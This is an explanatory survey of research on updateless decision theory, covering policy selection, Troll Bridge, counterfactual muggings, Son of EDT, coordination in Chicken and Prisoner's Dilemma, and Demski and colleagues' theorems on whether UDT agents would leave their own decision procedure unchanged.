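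All these results depend on a good choice of f, and Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide immediately how to respond. He was told that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognize a mugging. Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how to use the beliefs at f(n). Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the problem, replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much but base the first choice on sillier beliefs. Soto argued that no general rule can find the right stopping point, because an agent would already have to know which information it wanted to act on.

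### Troll Bridge and the locked-in policy

Adjusting f doesn't help with a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent can stay where it is and get 5, or cross a bridge to get 10. If the agent crosses while exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Crossing by choice is safe, so the agent should cross. But Demski sketches a proof that a policy-selection agent comes to refuse to cross, except when it explores.

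Suppose the early stage has found a proof that crossing leads to 0. It won't choose a program that crosses, since staying is worth 5. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent can follow this reasoning to prove that *if* there is a proof that crossing leads to 0, then crossing leads to 0. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to 0, and it stays.

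An agent that begins with the correct belief that crossing is safe will still find this proof eventually. A slow-growing f only delays the discovery, because f(n) must keep growing for the agent's early beliefs to improve.

Demski had not checked the argument in detail. Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth strongly favoured crossing. Demski expected such a trader to lose its influence as soon as the inductor began proving that crossing was bad, at least if the inductor's probability for a statement jumps to 100% when it proves that statement. An inductor that adjusted more gradually might block a step of the proof.

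Policy selection has a further limitation when the agent chooses one program for a whole series of decisions. The program would have little reason to replace itself with another that runs about as fast, since it could use the inductor to predict what the other program would do and then do that. Demski thought something like this could probably be proved, given a limit on the programs' running time. But the stability would come from locking in an early choice. The chosen program might be clever enough to imitate better ones, but this isn't guaranteed. It would be more satisfying to have an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow without wanting to change how it decides, but Demski doubted that policy selection would lead to one.

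### Which information to act on

An agent doesn't have to treat everything it learns the same way. Demski and colleagues show this with a counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely. Before the toss that counts, the agent watches several demonstration tosses. The stakes are $10 and $100, as before. The agent's best policy depends on what Omega assumes the agent would have seen during the demonstration tosses.

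Suppose first that Omega keeps the evidence fixed and asks what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same demonstration. If the evidence makes the probability of heads h, a policy of paying is worth (1 − h) × $100 − h × $10 on average. This is positive only if h is below 10/11, so the agent should estimate the coin's bias before deciding whether to pay. After eight heads in eight tosses, h is 9/10 and paying gains $1 on average. After ten heads in ten, h is 11/12 and paying loses about 83 cents.

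Now suppose that Omega considers every demonstration the agent might have seen, instead of keeping the evidence fixed. On tails, it pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying across those demonstrations. Let w be the probability of any one demonstration. Agreeing to pay after seeing that demonstration costs the agent at most w × $10 on average. It also raises the agent's chance of receiving $100 on tails by w. Before the demonstration, tails has a probability of one half, so this is worth 0.5 × w × $100 = w × $50. The agent should therefore pay no matter which demonstration it sees, even if it sees ten heads in a row.

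An agent following UDT thus uses the evidence exactly when Omega uses it in its reasoning. More generally, the expected utility of a choice φ is the sum over possible observations o of p(o | φ) × E(u | φ, o). If choosing differently after one observation barely changes the probabilities or the other terms, the agent can choose as if it had revised its beliefs after that observation. An agent that treated the results of computations this way could often correct its poor early beliefs, which would reduce the harm from committing early.

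Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to build such an agent. Thinking for longer changes an agent's beliefs without giving it anything that clearly counts as an observation. They suggest treating the agent's complete list of beliefs as the observation, but a statement of the whole list is far longer than any statement a logical inductor has so far assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for beliefs about such long statements, but other gaps remain.

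A May 2018 forum post expressing doubts about updatelessness had already made a similar point about evidence. In its example, an agent may look at the first of two bits. The first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 75% of the time. If the second bit is 0, Omega asks for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays $2, provided the agent would have paid the $1. An agent that always pays makes 50 cents on average. If Omega's counterfactual holds the first bit fixed, an agent that looks at it and pays only when it is 1 makes 62.5 cents on average. If the counterfactual can change the first bit, the agent should choose its policy before looking. The post concluded that an agent should learn as much as it can about whatever the predictor will hold fixed before choosing a policy.

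This advice is hard to apply when the counterfactual is mathematically impossible. Omega would have to decide which of a logical inductor's calculations to alter, and keeping a false digit consistent with other mathematical facts would mean changing more and more of mathematics. Suppose that the digit is really odd and that Omega simulates two agents in a world where it is supposedly even, altering only the calculations it recognizes. The first agent's traders use methods that Omega misses, so this agent still knows that the digit is odd, concludes that the situation isn't real, and pays, since paying there costs it nothing. The second agent's traders accept the false digit, so it refuses. In the real world, Omega then rewards only the first agent, because of a detail in how the two do arithmetic. The post called this an unfair test and denied that there is any well-defined impossible world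 for an agent to care about.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the objection is much weaker in the version of the mugging where Omega makes its estimate before anyone can compute the digit. The post's author accepted that agents could handle difficult cases by using policy selection or rewriting themselves, but did not consider this a principled solution.

### Son of EDT

Others doubt that an agent should defer to its early beliefs at all. Cole Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) argues that updatelessness makes bad starting beliefs much more dangerous. An ordinary agent can usually correct its mistakes as it learns, but an updateless agent keeps judging policies by its original beliefs. It might therefore follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

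It is also unclear how far back the agent should go. Wyeth spent a week discussing this with researchers who work on updateless theories and found no agreement. On one view, the agent should go back to before it existed, because someone may have studied its code when deciding whether to create it. Demski describes a creator who runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but prefers planting them to never existing. Policy selection can recommend planting them only if the agent chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists. At that point, the agent would know almost nothing about the world it was making commitments for.

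Wyeth suggests Son of EDT as a more conventional alternative. An EDT agent would use everything it currently knows to decide which commitments to make, and rewrite itself accordingly. It should do well in any Newcomb-like problem it foresees. Wyeth expects it to act about as reasonably as a UDT agent, except perhaps in cases connected with its creation. It might also handle mathematics better, because each time it rewrote itself, it could use all the results it had reached. If it needed to do a lot of mathematics before seeing any reason to rewrite itself, its first commitments would be fairly well informed.

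But an EDT agent free to rewrite itself might start as soon as it is switched on, when it knows almost nothing. Son of EDT could then inherit many of UDT's problems with bad starting beliefs. Wyeth doesn't blame EDT for this, since letting a new agent modify itself is unsafe under any decision theory unless someone can undo the changes and restart it. Waiting causes problems too. An EDT agent that has already computed the digit of π will see no reason to become an agent that pays, and one that has learned of a rival's commitment may give in to it. Son of EDT therefore still faces Wei Dai's trade-off, and the outcome depends on when the agent first rewrites itself.

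Wyeth also concedes that Son of EDT may not be a clean decision theory. EDT recommends changing itself, perhaps through increasingly obscure modifications that end in a policy nobody can understand. Wyeth suspects that the result would be less mysterious, and that researchers could still analyse how it behaves in the problems they care about. On this view, people already reason in much the same way when they use what they know about the world to decide which agent would be best to build.

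### Agents with different starting beliefs

Agents with different beliefs might choose policies that work badly together, even if each chose well given its own beliefs. Demski concluded in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that UDT offers no conceptual tools for coordination among several agents. In 2024, Soto developed this concern with the game of Chicken. An agent that thinks its opponents will probably give way may commit to driving straight before it learns more. If its opponent starts out thinking the same about it and also commits, they crash, even though each chose the policy with the highest expected value given its beliefs.

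One commenter replied that an updateless agent never needs to fear information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the earlier self still had to decide which information should affect the agent's acts. In Chicken, an agent that lets its choice depend on what the other driver does can avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this can exploit it. If the agent ignores what the other driver does, it may crash into someone equally stubborn. Agents with different starting beliefs will make different decisions about which information to use. An agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

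Another commenter proposed that agents ignore their observations when choosing a policy but always use the results of their computations. Such agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking. They would lose money in π muggings unless they had committed in advance, but the commenter expected such cases to be rare. Soto replied that bargaining could create equivalent situations, even if the exact mugging might be rare. An agent might accept the proposed rule if it were confident that everyone else would too, but others might still see an advantage in committing before working out the consequences. Soto thought it less likely than not that most superintelligent systems would converge on the same degree of updatelessness.

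## Would an updateless agent leave itself unchanged?

An updateless agent already acts as it would have committed itself to act, so it seems to have no reason to build a different kind of successor. If that is right, Son of UDT is UDT, which would set the theory apart from CDT and EDT. But this remained a conjecture for over fifteen years after Wei Dai proposed UDT. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues published what they believe are the first theorems on the question, though they describe their proofs as sketches.

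### Tiling and trust

An agent can be modeled as a series of stages, each of which makes one decision. An earlier stage trusts a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to change how the later one decides. A set of properties tiles if agents with those properties don't want to change them, so the properties repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor. Trust depends on which changes are possible, because an agent might decline every small adjustment but welcome a complete rewrite.

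A desirable property rarely tiles on its own. An agent that avoids harming people might remove this restriction if its other properties gave it a reason to. A tiling proof must therefore cover enough of the agent's design to show that the agent would preserve every property the proof relies on.

Earlier work studied agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent would want to prove that whatever its successor proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can't prove this in general about its own proofs, so the agent could approve only successors that reasoned in a weaker system. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't prove that such agents tile. Demski came to prefer the probabilistic approach. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, he says that proving safety properties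 of the system overall is a better goal than trying to prove that every act is safe.

### Two versions of UDT

As *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, Wei Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, makes the same calculation as EDT but leaves out the agent's observations. Write π for the agent's policy, o for an observation and u for utility. Using the beliefs it had before observing anything, the agent chooses each response separately:

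π(o) = argmax over acts a of E[ u | π(o) = a ].

The condition "π(o) = a" means "I respond to o by doing a". The agent may be unsure how it would respond to other observations. Wei Dai later proposed UDT 1.1, which chooses all the responses together:

π = argmax over policies q of E[ u | π = q ].

Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference with two buttons. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. The agent remembers these rules throughout.

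Let r be the agent's prior probability that it presses red in the first round. Suppose its choice in the second round is no evidence about its choice in the first. In the second round, a UDT 1.0 agent values red at r × $5 and green at (1 − r) × $10, so it presses red if r is above two thirds. The same reasoning applies to the first round. An agent that strongly expects itself to press red will therefore press red twice and get $5. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies and presses green twice.

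The trap depends on the agent knowing which round it is in. If the experimenter made the rounds indistinguishable, a single response would determine both presses, and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

A UDT 1.0 agent in this trap has a reason to rewrite itself. Suppose that in the first round it can both press green and install a rule to press green in the second. This option is worth $10, while pressing red is worth at most $5, so the agent installs the rule. Its successor acts as UDT 1.1 would have recommended from the start. Any proof that UDT 1.0 leaves itself unchanged must therefore exclude such coordination failures.

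### Why the environment has to be fair

An environment can reward agents for abandoning any decision theory, so Demski and colleagues assume that the agent's problem is fair, meaning that success depends only on how rational the agent is. A fair problem can punish agents for walking east, since they can walk another way, but not for running on one type of processor or being written in C++ instead of Python. Yudkowsky had earlier made the same point by saying that an agent's "ritual of cognition" shouldn't matter.

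To make this precise, they pair every self-modifying act with an imitation that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot might rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, or only pretend to. Any self-modifying policy then has an "effective" version, in which the agent performs the imitation and afterwards behaves as the modified agent would have. They assume *policy fairness*, which means that two policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility.

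Under policy fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification (Theorem 1). Take any self-modifying policy q, and let q′ be its effective version. Since q′ involves no self-modification, it is its own effective version. The two policies share an effective version, so by policy fairness they have the same expected utility. The agent could therefore get any benefit of changing itself by behaving as the changed agent would.

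The word "strictly" matters. The agent may be indifferent between q and q′, and the theorem doesn't prevent an indifferent agent from modifying itself.

Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for another reason. UDT 1.1 settles every response in one calculation, so no stage of the agent has to trust another. They also consider it infeasible to build powerful agents this way, because an agent realistically has to do some new thinking when it meets a situation. They want proofs to satisfy what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, under which the earlier stage may be unable to predict what the later one will do and must trust it because of its general properties. Garrabrant's weak early agent is in this position when it chooses a program that it can't yet run.

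### Trust between separate decisions

UDT 1.0 fits the Vingean Principle better, because it chooses each response while unsure what its other responses will be. By Theorem 2, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying act, given policy fairness and an assumption called *policy coordination*. Policy coordination requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each response in that policy, evaluated separately, is at least as good as the agent's own response to the same observation.

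The button game violates policy coordination when the agent expects to press red. Pressing green twice is the better policy, but pressing green in either round looks worse than pressing red.

To prove the theorem, suppose the agent strictly prefers some self-modifying act. Policy fairness implies that the effective version of its policy is just as good overall. Policy coordination then implies that the imitation is at least as good as the self-modifying act, which contradicts the supposition.

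In this proof, the agent's trust in itself follows almost directly from the assumption that its separate decisions fit together. Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable". Theorem 3 establishes the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 from assumptions that require the agent to reason about how it will decide.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A self-modifying act changes exactly one response, to a different observation, and can't install another self-modifying act. |
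| Fine-grained fairness | Making a change is worth the same as imitating it while already having the response it would install. |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent may know only that its other response will be the one that belongs to the best pair of responses. It still expects to do at least as well as the best specific pair would. |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the other response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair. |
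| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though it may not know what it will choose. |

Suppose the agent considers an act m that would modify it to respond with b to some later observation. ("Later" is for convenience, since the formal model doesn't represent time explicitly.) The proof shows that m is worth no more than the best act that involves no self-modification.

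1. By limited self-modification and fine-grained fairness, m is worth the same as imitating m and already having the response b.
2. The imitation is an ordinary act, so this combination is worth no more than the best pair consisting of an ordinary act now and a response later.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent can get at least the value of that pair by choosing the best ordinary act now, given that its later response will be whichever one belongs to the best pair.
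4. By action coordination, that later response is also the one that looks best on its own.
5. By knowledge of its decision procedure, the agent already expects to choose the response that looks best on its own. Adding this as a condition changes nothing, so the value reached in step 3 is just the value of the best ordinary act.

In the button game, an agent that is sure it will press green in the second round already values pressing green now at $10, so installing a rule adds nothing. If the agent expects to press red, action coordination fails, because red looks like the best single action even though the best pair of actions includes green.

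An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix, used a stricter condition instead of action coordination: learning one response could never change which other response was best. The button game violates this condition even for an agent that expects to press green, since learning that it had pressed red in one round would make red the better choice in the other. The main version therefore covers some situations where responses depend on one another.

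### The weaknesses of Theorem 3

Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe". They think a better theorem could relax these limits but not remove them, at least for agents that learn. If a modification changes infinitely many responses, the agent will never see all the consequences, so it can't learn from experience whether the modification was good.

Their model also treats self-modifications as a special class of acts that always work. In a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, any act might disrupt the agent's computation, with a probability that depends on the agent's beliefs. Demski describes this change in *Understanding Trust project update* and considers it an incremental improvement. The work grew out of Garrabrant's interest in letting instances of UDT communicate (Demski, 2025).

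Faith in joint argmax is a more troubling assumption. The theorem requires that when an agent has a procedure for finding the best response, its estimate of that response's value is at least as high as if it knew which response the procedure would find. This is stronger than believing that the procedure will find a good response, which is reasonable. Demski and colleagues compare the requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They concede that it almost violates the Vingean Principle, because the agent must evaluate its later act as well as if it could predict it, even though it doesn't have to predict it.

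If the agent falls slightly short of this standard, so that its estimate is too low by ε, the rest of the proof still works, and no self-modifying act can look better than the best ordinary act by more than ε. The draft *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* makes this point and also tries to show that the shortfall would shrink on average as an agent learned.

The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a way to do this without contradiction, but it can't feasibly be computed.

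### Agents with limited computing power

Nobody has published a comparable theorem for an agent that is updateless about the results of computations. Demski and Soto specified a version of UDT for such agents in 2023, but Demski and colleagues describe it as not very good, and it didn't lead to a tiling theorem. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction, which Demski hoped to improve on.

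Treating the agent's complete list of beliefs as its observation also complicates UDT 1.0's calculation. The agent would have to estimate how well a given response to that enormous list would turn out, using what it has learned from much shorter statements about the consequences of its acts.

Demski and colleagues suggest two further rules. The first is that the agent's expected value for A + B should equal its expected value for A plus its expected value for B. The second, proposed by Soto, is that an agent confident that something holds in every case should be equally confident that it holds in each particular case, even one that takes a very long statement to describe. They conjecture that some version of these rules would allow a more realistic tiling theorem, "if still woefully unrealistic".

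An updateless agent with limited computing power has poor early beliefs, which is another reason to doubt that it should want to stay as it is. In a forum discussion before the theorems appeared, Demski argued that an agent comparing sets of beliefs by the decisions they lead to will tend to rate its own highest, and so trust them, only if it can write out the alternatives in full. An agent can think that its later beliefs will be more accurate without knowing what they will be. Demski expected that an updateless agent with very broad starting beliefs would probably modify itself out of ignorance.

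The theorems don't settle this disagreement, because they assume that the agent can evaluate its options consistently. Demski has since turned to a simpler question about agents that do revise their beliefs. In his project description for MATS, a research mentoring programme, he asks when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, and the other represents progress in AI.

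### When a later decision is evidence of different things

A separate challenge to the idea that UDT tiles applies even with unlimited computing power. It starts from an example in Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, in which an EDT agent prefers not to build an updateless successor.

Alice and Bob each build an agent, and the two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice can build either a defector, which never pays, or an updateless EDT agent, which would use Alice's present beliefs to evaluate its own choice about paying. She thinks Bob is equally likely to build a defector or an updateless agent. If both build updateless agents, the agents will almost certainly make the same choice. Nobody can observe or predict what the other side does, and Alice's choice of what to build gives her no evidence about Bob's choice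 or how his agent will act.

An updateless agent built by Alice would pay. It would treat paying as evidence that Bob's agent, if also updateless, pays too, which makes paying worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. Not paying would be worth almost nothing, since Bob's agent, if updateless, would probably not pay either.

Alice, however, expects 0.5 × $10 = $5 from Bob's side whatever she builds, because an updateless agent built by Bob would reason in the same way and pay. She builds a defector because it lets her keep all $5, while an updateless agent would spend $1 of it.

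The updateless agent uses Alice's beliefs but asks what its own choice is evidence of, while Alice cares what her own choice is evidence of. Finnveden concludes that Son of EDT is not the most natural version of updateless EDT. This conclusion narrows Garrabrant's claim that Son of X and logical updatelessness are the same. The claim still holds if an updateless agent carries out a policy its earlier self chose, but not if it makes a fresh decision later using its earlier self's beliefs.

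Finnveden expects Son of EDT to cooperate with agents whose choices were correlated with its parent's, much as Son of CDT responds only to predictions its parent could still influence. It would also look for evidence about those correlations, so it would have more reason to help Carol if it discovered that she had reasoned very much as Alice did when Alice chose her successor. But it should ignore Alice's actual choice when estimating how strongly Carol's choice was evidence about Alice's. Once Alice's choice is known, Carol's choice gives no further evidence about it, so the correlation would seem to disappear.

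These results hold only if the agents cannot observe or predict one another. Finnveden notes that if Alice and Bob could each see what the other had built, building an updateless agent would be much better than building a defector.

In the same forum discussion, a commenter argued that the example also applies to agents that are already updateless. Suppose Alice follows updateless EDT and can stay as she is or turn herself into a defector. She still decides separately whether to rewrite herself and, later, whether to pay, and by her starting beliefs the two decisions can be evidence of different things. With the same numbers, staying as she is gives her $4 and becoming a defector gives her $5. She would rewrite herself, so Son of UDT would not be UDT.

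This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the example violates their fairness assumptions. Under fine-grained fairness, installing a rule never to pay should be worth the same as already being an agent that would choose not to pay. For Alice, installing the rule is worth $5, but choosing not to pay later is worth almost nothing, because it is evidence that Bob's agent won't pay either.

Demski replied that tiling results always depend on assumptions, so it is more useful to ask when a theory tiles than whether it does. To him, the counterexample seemed to disappear if an act had the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forced the agent to perform it. He acknowledged that this was a big assumption, but he expected to need one of that kind. He thought that binding oneself now and choosing the same act later differed only in the ritual of cognition, which a fair environment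 would ignore. He didn't think the example did much damage to the spirit of UDT.

The commenter agreed that the assumption would probably defeat the counterexample, but considered it too large to make for practical purposes. Suppose a human can either program an AI to perform a certain act or let the AI decide for itself a thousand years later, when it has become a superintelligence using a computer the size of Jupiter. The human's decision would probably correlate mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, while the superintelligence's would correlate mostly with those of other superintelligences. The commenter thought it would be a big deal if that weren't true.

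This case is hard to dismiss as unfair in the way that punishing agents for using Python is unfair, because nobody in it rewards or penalizes a way of thinking. The two decisions come from very different minds, so it would be surprising if they were evidence of the same things.

Demski acknowledged that UDT may need generalizing and said he would prefer a theory that tiled under weaker assumptions. He treats assumptions like this one as sanity checks. If UDT stops tiling without them but still chooses its successor in a reasonable way, he would count that as a success. Alice's choice is reasonable by her own beliefs, since $5 is more than $4. But if Bob believes and reasons as she does, both build defectors and get nothing, while two updateless agents would have earned them $9 each.
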